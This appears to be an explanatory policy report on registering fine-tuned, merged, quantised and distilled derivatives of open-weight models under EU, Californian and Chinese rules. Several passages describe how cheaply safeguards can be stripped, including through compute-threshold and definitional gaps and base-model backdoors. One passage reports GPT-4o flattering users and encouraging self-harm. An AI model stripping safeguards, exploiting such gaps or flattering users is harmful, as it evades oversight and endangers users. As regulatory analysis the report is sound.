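# Legal and practical limits on registering fine-tuned and derivative open-weight models

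## Open-weight models, their derivatives and what registration asks

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the architecture, which sets how those numbers combine, are enough to run the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Nvidia, Meta and many smaller developers publish open-weight models, mostly through the website Hugging Face. People who download a model often alter it and publish the result as their own. The altered model is called a derivative, and the model it came from is its base.

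Some governments now require developers to file information about certain AI models with a public authority. This requirement is fairly simple to apply to a company that trains a large model and sells access to it. It is harder to apply to derivatives of open-weight models, because outsiders make them in very large numbers from weights that the original developer no longer controls. How far the requirement can extend to derivatives depends partly on the law and partly on what anyone can learn from a model's weights.

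### Why nobody can recall a published copy

NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report that developers who publish a model's weights give up control over what users do with them and mostly can't monitor it either. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, but people who already have the file can still share it by other means. Developers can also release weights without relying on a website, as the French company Mistral did when it released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator.

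*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran only on servers the company controlled. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

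"Irreversible" slightly overstates what happens in practice. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. It is harder to reach someone running a small model on a laptop this way.

Regulators care about derivatives because the results of a safety test on the base model may not hold for the copies people make from it. Casper and colleagues and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) both conclude that anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's built-in safeguards at little cost.

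### How people make derivatives

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. In full fine-tuning every weight is free to change, and the result is a complete model with the same size and architecture as its base, which runs without it. The weights usually end up close to where they started. (Tests of a model's origin exploit that closeness.)

To make an adapter, the modifier leaves the base weights unchanged, trains a small set of added weights and publishes only those. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), writes the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16.8 million numbers, two thin tables 16 numbers wide hold about 131,000 between them. The resulting file does nothing until someone loads it together with the right base. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) took a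 random sample of 80 public adapters from two model families and found that only six passed an audit for their declared base. The failures include adapters that work perfectly well on a neighbouring version of the same model. This kind of mismatch was the most common fault, both in that sample and in further samples from three other models. A regulator may therefore find that an adapter's stated base is wrong even though nobody meant to deceive.

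Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. It needs no training or new data. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes reasoning models produced by an automated search over ways of merging existing ones. A merge has several parents, which may have different licences and come from different countries, so a form with a single box for "base model" does not suit it.

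A quantised copy has the same weights at lower precision, for example 4 bits per weight instead of 16. It behaves much like the original and fits on a smaller machine. Third parties make most of these copies, and users often prefer them. By 22 April 2026, the official Darwin files had about 33,000 downloads, while quantised versions from one uploader, bartowski, had about 45,700.

Distillation differs from the other methods because the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying any of the teacher's weights. Whether the student counts as a derivative of the teacher is disputed. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models of January 2025 are a complicated case. DeepSeek made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its own R1 model. Their weights therefore descend from Alibaba's and Meta's models, though much of their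 reasoning ability came from DeepSeek.

None of this costs much for a model of ordinary size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, which is a lot for a custom dataset, takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs around 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, so the job would take one chip a little over three hours and cost about $10 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as much text.

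Distillation adds the cost of the teacher model's output. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, so 100 million tokens would cost $440. The table applies the same assumptions to each kind of derivative. These are rough estimates for one successful run and exclude wages, data preparation and failed attempts.

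| Derivative of an 8-billion-weight model | File that results | What it shares with the base | Computing time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | Complete model, about 16 GB | Architecture; weights close to the base's | About 3 chip-hours, $10; needs several chips at once for memory |
| Adapter | Added weights only, about 80 MB | Contains none of the base's weights but cannot run without them | About 2 chip-hours, $7; one chip is enough |
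| Merge | Complete model, about 16 GB | A blend of the parents' weights | Minutes on an ordinary computer; more if a search tries many blends |
| Quantised copy, 4-bit | Complete model, 4 to 5 GB | The same weights, rounded | Minutes, close to nothing |
| Distilled model | Complete model of any size | No weights from the teacher | About $450 if the student is an existing model; the price of a full training run if it is not |

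Lack of skill and hardware is a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than cost. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning came from people who needed help with the process, and that discussion of fine-tuning was concentrated on small models. The largest open model of early 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Hardly any individuals can fully fine-tune a model that large, but some people do quantise it, which is much easier.

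### How many there are, and who makes them

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's summary of the company's autumn report. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the company's summer report. Not all of these models are derivatives, and many are unrelated to chatbots.

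Qwen, Alibaba's model family, is the most common base, but the number of derivatives attributed to it depends heavily on the counting method. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. The August figure was 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to a passage of the summer report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. By the end of November, it was over 170,000. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared that claim with Hugging Face's lower count, but also noted that Hugging Face's data do not cover private deployments or models distributed elsewhere, and that Alibaba runs its own distribution site, ModelScope. Some of the gap may therefore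 consist of derivatives that Hugging Face does not count.

According to the same passage, Qwen gains 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. At 200 a day, a register that covered all of them would receive about 73,000 filings a year for this family alone.

All these numbers depend on labels that uploaders write. Hugging Face identifies a model's base from the uploader's description of the model, and surveys such as *The ATOM Report* (2026) build their derivative counts on the site's data. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single marker for quantised copies, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" (a file format for running models on ordinary computers) and "4bit", excluding "unquantized". Adapters are easier to list, and *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories.

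Some derivatives are more than one step removed from a big company's release. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced family trees in which people fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. Licences drifted along these trees from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, which one would not expect if modifiers faithfully passed on the terms they received. This suggests that modifiers might also fail to pass on a filing duty imposed by contract.

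Most of these models are rarely downloaded. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of them have never reached 200 downloads, while the most downloaded 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. A regulator interested only in widespread use could ignore nearly everything outside that 1.5%, which is still some 44,000 repositories. But popularity is a poor guide to danger, because someone who alters a model for a harmful purpose needs only one copy.

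There are few direct figures on how many derivatives come from identifiable firms, but the indirect ones all suggest a shift away from industry. Hugging Face puts industry's share of activity at around 70% before 2022 and roughly 37% in 2025, while independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage the major base models.

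Shares of downloads also overstate how many models come from firms, because firms' models tend to be the popular ones. Firms publish a very small share of the models. Nvidia and AMD published more new open models than any other company in the first seven months of 2026, a little over 200 each, but together that was roughly one in a thousand of the about 530,000 models the site added. Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to the GGUF format, according to The AI Wire, which takes the figure from the summer report.

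A Hugging Face account may not correspond to an identifiable person, and the uploader may now be software. According to 凤凰网, about one in seven of the site's new repositories in September 2026 (including datasets and apps as well as models) came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. Somebody presumably started each agent, but that person may not know what it published.

### What registration is, and what it is for

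Registration is a duty to give an authority specified information about a model or its maker, without having to wait for approval. A car owner, for example, registers a car by sending in a name, an address and a chassis number. People often confuse registration with three similar duties.

Notification is narrower than registration. It requires someone to report a particular event to the authority, such as a release or a serious accident, and one message can be enough, whereas a register entry is a standing record that the registrant normally has to keep up to date. Licensing is much more demanding than registration because the applicant needs the authority's approval before acting, and the authority can refuse. Labelling involves no authority at the time of publication. The maker attaches information to the product for whoever obtains it, like the ingredients list on a food packet. For a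 model, that would be a statement in the file or on its download page.

A procedure that a statute calls registration may work more like licensing. Under US securities law, for example, a company may not sell shares to the public until its registration takes effect. The distinction matters for open weights because nobody can recall a published copy. Registration can at best tell the authority about a release that should not happen, and only licensing can stop it. However, licensing derivatives would require officials to approve hundreds of uploads a day, and it would raise much more serious constitutional problems in the United States. A label takes almost no effort to add and travels with the file, but the next person to modify the model can delete it.

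A regulator wants a register primarily to know which models exist and who answers for them. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for a harm, and that researchers struggle to track where the models spread and what people use them for. A register that reliably recorded which model each derivative came from would help most when a problem arose in a base model. If a popular base model turned out to contain a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), the regulator could look up the derivatives likely to have inherited it, write to their makers and draw a sample for testing.

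However, a downstream modifier can put only limited information on the registration form. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information required by the standard definition of open source AI. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model whose training data is undisclosed can describe the new data and name the base, but will mostly be unable to answer questions about how the base was trained, whatever the penalty. Even a complete, accurate entry does not by itself make a model safer.

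### What has to be true for the duty to reach a derivative

Suppose someone merges two fine-tuned versions of Qwen, quantises the result to 4 bits and uploads it under a pseudonym. A registration duty applies to that file only if six conditions are met.

1. **The definition covers it.** The law has to treat the file as a model in its own right. A legislator might well say yes for the merge and no for the quantised copy, which is the same model, rounded.

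2. **Something triggers the duty.** That could be publication, commercial use, a number of users or an amount of computing used in training. The merge involved no training, so a compute threshold that looks only at the modifier's own work would never be met.

3. **There is an identifiable registrant.** The candidates here are the uploader, the two people who did the fine-tuning, Alibaba, Hugging Face, and any business that later puts the file to use. The law has to pick one, and that one has to have a name and an address.

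4. **The authority may lawfully demand the filing.** It needs a statute that gives it the power and reaches the registrant's country. In the United States the demand also has to survive the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of speech, which limits how far government can make people disclose information or restrict what they publish.

5. **Someone can notice that a filing is missing.** An empty space in a register looks the same whether no model exists or its maker kept quiet. The authority would have to find the upload by some other route and then establish that it descends from Qwen, if the uploader has not said so.

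6. **There is someone to penalise.** A fine works on a person or company with assets, in a place where courts will enforce it. This need not be the registrant. A law could punish a business for running an unregistered model, or a host for offering one, and leave the pseudonymous uploader alone.

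## Which derivatives a rule counts as new models

Legislators have mostly used a single threshold, set by the amount of computing that went into a model, to decide both what counts as a new model and when duties apply. For a derivative, they must also decide whether to count only the modifier's computing or the original developer's as well. The EU and California have answered this differently, but under both sets of rules almost nobody who alters an open-weight model today becomes responsible for a new one.

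### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops a model capable of a wide range of tasks and places it on the European market under their own name. Offering a free download can count as placing a model on the market, but only "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude some hobbyists. Although the Act does not specify when someone who alters another provider's model becomes a provider too, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do.

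The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models). Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

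The line is relative so that people who modify small models and people who modify large ones face the same test. By the earlier estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Full fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so P cancels out when one divides the modifier's compute by the original developer's. The test then comes down to data. A modifier crosses the line by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

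If a modifier cannot reasonably learn or estimate the base model's compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, if it does not. The Act's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10<sup>25</sup>, and 10<sup>23</sup> is the level above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

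A modifier whose model counts as new is responsible only for the modification. The documentation covers the changes and the new data, so the modifier doesn't have to describe training data they never saw. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties for systemic-risk models.

All this applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that further training by the original provider never produces a new model. If Alibaba trained one of its Qwen models on 50% more data, the result would still count as the same model, although an outsider who did the same work would create a second one.

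The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The compute thresholds may change, since reviewing them was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

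The principle and the compute threshold don't quite match. A fine-tune that strips the safeguards out of a systemic-risk model may use little compute, but it could well change the model's systemic risk significantly, and on the principle alone its maker might be a provider. But the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines treats the threshold as the test and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". If an official relied on the principle to pursue such a modifier, the modifier could cite the FAQ in response.

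### How far a fine-tune is from the line

For a base model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The table compares three fine-tuning runs with that threshold. The costs use the chip speed and $3 hourly rent assumed earlier.

| New training data | Compute | Rough cost | Modifier knows the base's compute | Modifier cannot know or estimate it |
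|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $90 | 50,000 times below the line | About 800 times below |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $88,000 | 50 times below | Above the line |
| 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $4.4 million | At the line | About 60 times above |

The factor of 50,000 would be the same for an 8-billion-parameter base trained on 15 trillion tokens, since the size cancels out.

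The second row is odd because someone who adds 100 billion tokens is far below the threshold if the base model's compute is public, but becomes a provider if it is secret. A general-purpose model without systemic risk usually takes between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so the threshold, a third of that, is between 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. When the base model's compute is unknown, the Commission substitutes the bottom of this range, which can make the threshold up to 100 times lower. The difference is small for the smallest base models. The annex to the guidelines includes a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and a third of that is only 30% above the Commission's substitute value.

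Open weights reduce this problem because anyone can count the parameters in a published file. The modifier then needs only the number of training tokens, and the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. However, a developer that keeps its token count secret may lower the threshold at which derivatives of its model count as new models.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test now and calls the test primarily forward-looking. It expects more modifiers to meet it as they use more compute. But the threshold rises with the base model's training data, and is 12 trillion tokens for a base trained on 36 trillion. More modifiers will therefore reach it only if their datasets grow faster than those of the original developers.

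### California's two attempts

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in September 2024. Its text is still useful because it defines a derivative in unusual detail.

The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million on them. An earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the compute used to train the original model, where the EU's similar test uses a third. That draft also required developers to give modifiers the information needed to apply the test, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

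With a fixed number, the modifier doesn't have to find out exactly how much compute the base model took. But a fixed number doesn't scale with the size of the base. 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is 30% of the compute for a base of 10<sup>26</sup>, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a base ten times larger.

Below that line, the bill also defined a "covered model derivative". This category extended the original developer's duty of care to what other people did with the model. Making a derivative did not turn the modifier into a developer. The category included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

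Read literally, that last item leaves out practically every fine-tune people make. At $3 an hour, $10 million buys about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $62 million, so the item would have covered only fine-tunes that cost between $10 million and about $62 million. An exact copy and a $20 million fine-tune both counted as derivatives, but a $100 fine-tune did not unless it fell under another item on the list. It is hard to believe that the drafters intended this.

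The result is even stranger because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. A person who removed a model's safeguards by editing the weights directly would have made a derivative, but apparently not if they did it by training the model on a small dataset of harmful answers.

California's second attempt, *California SB 53* (2025), became law and has been in effect since 1 January 2026, although some provisions start a year later, according to the National Law Review. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the total as cumulative.

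If someone downloads an open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and fine-tunes it lightly, the result is a frontier model because its total computing power exceeds the threshold. Whether that person owes any duties depends on the separate definition of a "frontier developer", which is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the definition of a frontier model requires.

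Someone who lightly fine-tunes a frontier model is very probably not a frontier developer. The clause on computing power is about the power that the person has used, and a light fine-tuner has used almost none. One could argue that compute from somebody else's original training run counts, because the definition of a frontier model includes that run. But the clause would then be redundant, since anyone who trained a frontier model would satisfy it automatically. The legislature also mentions avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier in its findings, which supports the narrower reading.

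The narrower reading also has odd results. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model, but no frontier developer has to report on it, because the original developer did not release this version. The same can happen when two companies each do part of the training. If one trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the result is a frontier model although neither company has used 10<sup>26</sup>. A company would become a frontier developer purely by modifying someone else's model only if the modification alone used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, over three times what SB 1047 required.

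A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models has to publish a report before it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The wording does not limit this to models the company trained, so a large laboratory might have to report a modification of a rival's open model that a start-up could release without a report.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. Compute does badly on this criterion because nobody can tell from a downloaded file how many tokens a modifier trained the model on.

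The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with a narrower version of the problem. It controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, starting at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, but did not cover published weights. Without an exception, a firm that fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private could have held controlled weights nearly identical to a file anyone could download. The rule therefore exempted some fine-tuned versions of published models. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so the exemption now matters only as a precedent.

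### Chains, merges and distilled models

The Commission compares each modification with the original model and has no rule for adding up successive ones. Suppose three firms modify a model in turn, and each uses just under a third of all the compute spent on it so far. The total grows by almost a third each time and reaches about 2.4 times the original. More than half of the compute in the final model was added after its first release, but none of the three firms has become a provider. If a single firm made all three modifications, the Commission could presumably treat them as one, because the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. That would be harder with three unconnected firms.

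Chains of fine-tunes are common on Hugging Face, but this loophole is of little use to most people in them. With the 70-billion-parameter base, each of the three firms would have to spend more than $4 million. It would take 50,000 of the $90 runs to add up to a third of the base's compute. SB 53 closes the gap for the model because it counts compute cumulatively, but on the narrower reading, no one in the chain has duties under it.

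Merging is a much easier way around a compute threshold because it involves no training. But when the Commission assesses whether a model has systemic risk, it counts the compute used to train the models being merged. Otherwise, a merge of two very powerful models would count as using almost no compute. Merging two fine-tunes of the same base should barely change the total, assuming the base's training is counted only once.

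It is less clear whether the person who merges the models becomes a provider. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters through training, and averaging two files involves hardly any. A search over many merges, like the one behind the Darwin models, takes longer, but much of that work is testing candidates. For systemic-risk models, the guidelines use the cumulative total, so one could argue that merging in a second model adds all of that model's training compute to the modification, which could make someone the provider of a systemic-risk model within hours.

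Distillation is the largest gap. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher model. When assessing systemic risk, it does count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training text, but this is very small. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter teacher that generates 100 million tokens uses about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If the text is public, this compute need not be counted at all, because the text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A student model can therefore acquire a good part of the ability of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations while its own total stays small. The Californian texts leave the same gap, because every derivative in SB 1047 was a copy of a covered model, and SB 53 adds up only modifications to an earlier model.

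In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg propose closing this gap with a presumption. A model distilled from one above a threshold would count as having the same generality and capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. This seems right for a developer who deliberately queries a teacher model millions of times. But much public text now comes from AI models, and a developer who trains on it may not know which models produced it. A strict presumption would make that developer responsible for a link to a teacher model that nobody can trace.

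### Whether compute is the right measure

There is a good, largely administrative case for a high compute threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that at least 201 models exceed 10<sup>23</sup> operations. An office with a modest staff can get to know the makers of 201 models, but not the makers of the 73,000 Qwen derivatives that appear in a year. A developer can also work out before starting whether a training run will cross a compute threshold, which is impossible with a test of what the finished model can do.

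Registration would also cost the modifier money, and a day of a lawyer's time costs many times more than a $90 fine-tune. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended that bill partly by arguing that it hardly applied to people who neither trained a $100 million model nor spent $10 million fine-tuning one. For most light fine-tunes, the original developer's documentation still covers nearly everything an official would want to know about the model.

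The objection to compute thresholds is that compute measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Removing safeguards, the modification that worries regulators most, takes so little compute that it falls far below every threshold discussed here. But a firm that trained a base model on another 5 trillion tokens of harmless text in a neglected language would cross the EU's threshold.

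Hacker and Holweg argue that the Act must cover some modifiers, using the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on posts from 4chan, a forum known for hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess or reduce the risks of the resulting "hate bot", because the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and the Act's rules for high-risk uses do not apply to an ordinary chatbot. But a dataset of forum posts is unlikely to come near a third of the base model's training data, so under the one-third test, probably still nobody would have to assess or reduce those risks.

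The strength of the objection depends on the duty. A high threshold makes sense for expensive obligations such as testing for catastrophic risk. It makes much less sense for a register meant to record which models descend from which, because naming a base model takes a minute and the register is useful only if it includes most derivatives. None of the rules above sets a separate, lower threshold for such a minimal filing.

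### Triggers that do not rely on compute alone

Hacker and Holweg accept that compute is a crude measure but point out that alternatives such as benchmark scores and parameter counts are crude too. They propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an exercise in which the people modifying a model consider the possible consequences to judge whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. They also recommend a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, and simpler compliance options for small firms.

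A test of this kind could cover the hate bot, but it would be much less certain. The modifier does the scanning, and a modifier who wants to avoid duties has a reason to find nothing. A company with a compliance department might scan properly and keep a record, but a pseudonymous uploader almost certainly won't. An official who found an unregistered derivative would then have to redo the assessment to show that a filing was due.

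Hacker and Holweg also think that a company can become a model's provider by putting its own name on it. The Act treats a company that puts its own brand on a high-risk AI system as the system's provider, and they would apply the same logic to general-purpose models. If a firm called PromptCompany offered its staff an open model as "PromptCompany-GPT", it would become the model's provider, but it would not if it used the name "UnicornGPT". This branding rule is very easy to check, but it could cover far more derivatives than the one-third test does, because people on Hugging Face often publish derivatives under their own names. The Commission did not adopt the rule in the guidelines.

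Another option is to assess how much a modification changes the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes two ways to do this. An assessor can measure the change directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, or use proxies such as the fine-tuning, compute and data that went into the modification.

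Direct measurement has an advantage over compute because it can detect a change however the modifier made it. It would pick up a merge that gained a new ability, and a distilled student if the assessor knew which teacher to compare it with. However, somebody has to run both models, choose the questions and decide how much difference makes a model new, since almost any fine-tune changes some answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues present their method as one part of a broader assessment, and that seems the most it could be. An authority could test a sample or investigate suspicious cases, but most uploaders could not use such a test to find out whether they have to file.

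A trigger based on use applies regardless of how the model was made. The AI Act already has one for AI systems, meaning models together with the software around them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system designed for ordinary use that someone repurposes for a high-risk area. According to Hacker and Holweg, a personnel department that runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand. Mayer Brown notes that the high-risk duties for uses like recruitment start on 2 December 2027.

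A use trigger is attractive for open-weight derivatives because whoever must act is usually a business that regulators can find, and a business can tell that it is using a model to screen job applicants without knowing which model it was derived from. But a use trigger can't produce a complete list of derivatives, because those that nobody has put to a listed use are never registered. It also doesn't help with someone who downloads a model to commit a crime.

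The remaining candidate for a trigger is the removal of safeguards. SB 1047 named this as a kind of post-training modification but did not make it trigger obligations for the modifier. Such a trigger would at least target the relevant risk, and outsiders could check it more easily than compute. They could download the model, send it a standard set of dangerous requests and count the refusals.

A rule that requires a filing when someone removes a model's safeguards is hard to define. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose may weaken a model's refusals as a side effect, and the modifier would not know without testing. The rule could require intent, but the authority would then have to prove a stranger's intent. Some developers also publish an early version of a model, from before it was trained to refuse anything, alongside the finished one. A modifier who starts from the early version removes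 no safeguards and would not have to file, even if the result answers the same dangerous requests as a finished model with its safeguards removed.

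## Registration and filing duties now in force

China's main filing duty for generative AI has no compute threshold and applies to any company that offers a service to the public, whatever the size of the model behind it. The EU and the American states with frontier-model laws base their duties on the size of the model. A modest fine-tune can fall outside the Chinese duty if nobody offers it to the public as a service, and outside the EU and state rules because it took too little computing to make.

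### What China requires before launch

The duty comes from China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of public services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilization capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, as the lawyers 解 and 赵 explained in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). These services include chatbots, search engines and shopping apps, according to *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of Chinese and American policy by Jernite, Chen and colleagues from Hugging Face and elsewhere.

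A company that runs its own model must make a full filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. A company whose app just calls a model that someone else has already filed needs only to register with the regulator's local office.

Although this process is called "filing", the company has to wait for approval, which makes it much closer to licensing than to registration by the definitions used earlier. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government guide, sets out the steps. The applicant gets a form from the provincial office, tests its own model and hands in documents and test accounts. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves. If satisfied, they pass the case to the national regulator, which repeats both checks before it issues a filing number. An applicant who fails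 the national review has to start again.

According to Jernite and colleagues, applicants have to disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, the sources and legality of the training data, and the ratio of domestic to foreign data. They also have to run a standard set of sensitive prompts to show that the model's answers fit "Socialist Core Values". The Guangzhou guide adds blocked keywords and two kinds of test account, one with the extra content filters on and one with them off, so officials can see how the model behaves without them. The guide does not list the model's weights.

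Registration requires much of the same paperwork but no safety assessment report. Generative services also need a separate algorithm filing, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Fangda Partners in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Under the general rule for algorithm filings, providers must submit a form within ten working days after launch, a deadline similar to that of ordinary registration.

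A full filing takes three to six months, according to *CAC Filing System*, by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports quotes of ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) from agents who prepare the paperwork. At those rates, a company would have to spend at least 200 times the cost of the $10 fine-tune described earlier on paperwork before offering it to the Chinese public.

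The fines are small. The maximum for a missing algorithm filing is ¥100,000 (about $14,000), according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*. The authorities can also suspend the service, which would hurt most companies far more. App stores do some of the enforcing too. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT because they lacked permits the store believed they needed, as 解 and 赵 recount.

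Providers also have to display the filed model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page. This makes a missing filing much easier to notice in an app, where anyone can see that the number is absent, than in a model file on a download site, which doesn't show whether the model was filed.

### How many services China has on record

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a full filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table also includes end-2025 figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and June figures from Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. The end-2024 and August rows were calculated by subtracting later additions.

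| Date | Full filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Local offices added about 27 registrations a month in the first half of 2026 and about 112 a month in September and October. Most new entrants are therefore building on a model that someone else has filed.

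The two lists together hold 2,200 entries, about the number of derivatives that Qwen alone gains on Hugging Face in 11 days. The comparison is rough because the Chinese lists count services, not models, so one model can appear more than once. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model separately for its consumer app and for products it sells to businesses, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Sabio warns that an official filing may also use a technical name that differs from the brand. The lists would therefore be of little use for finding every model descended from Qwen.

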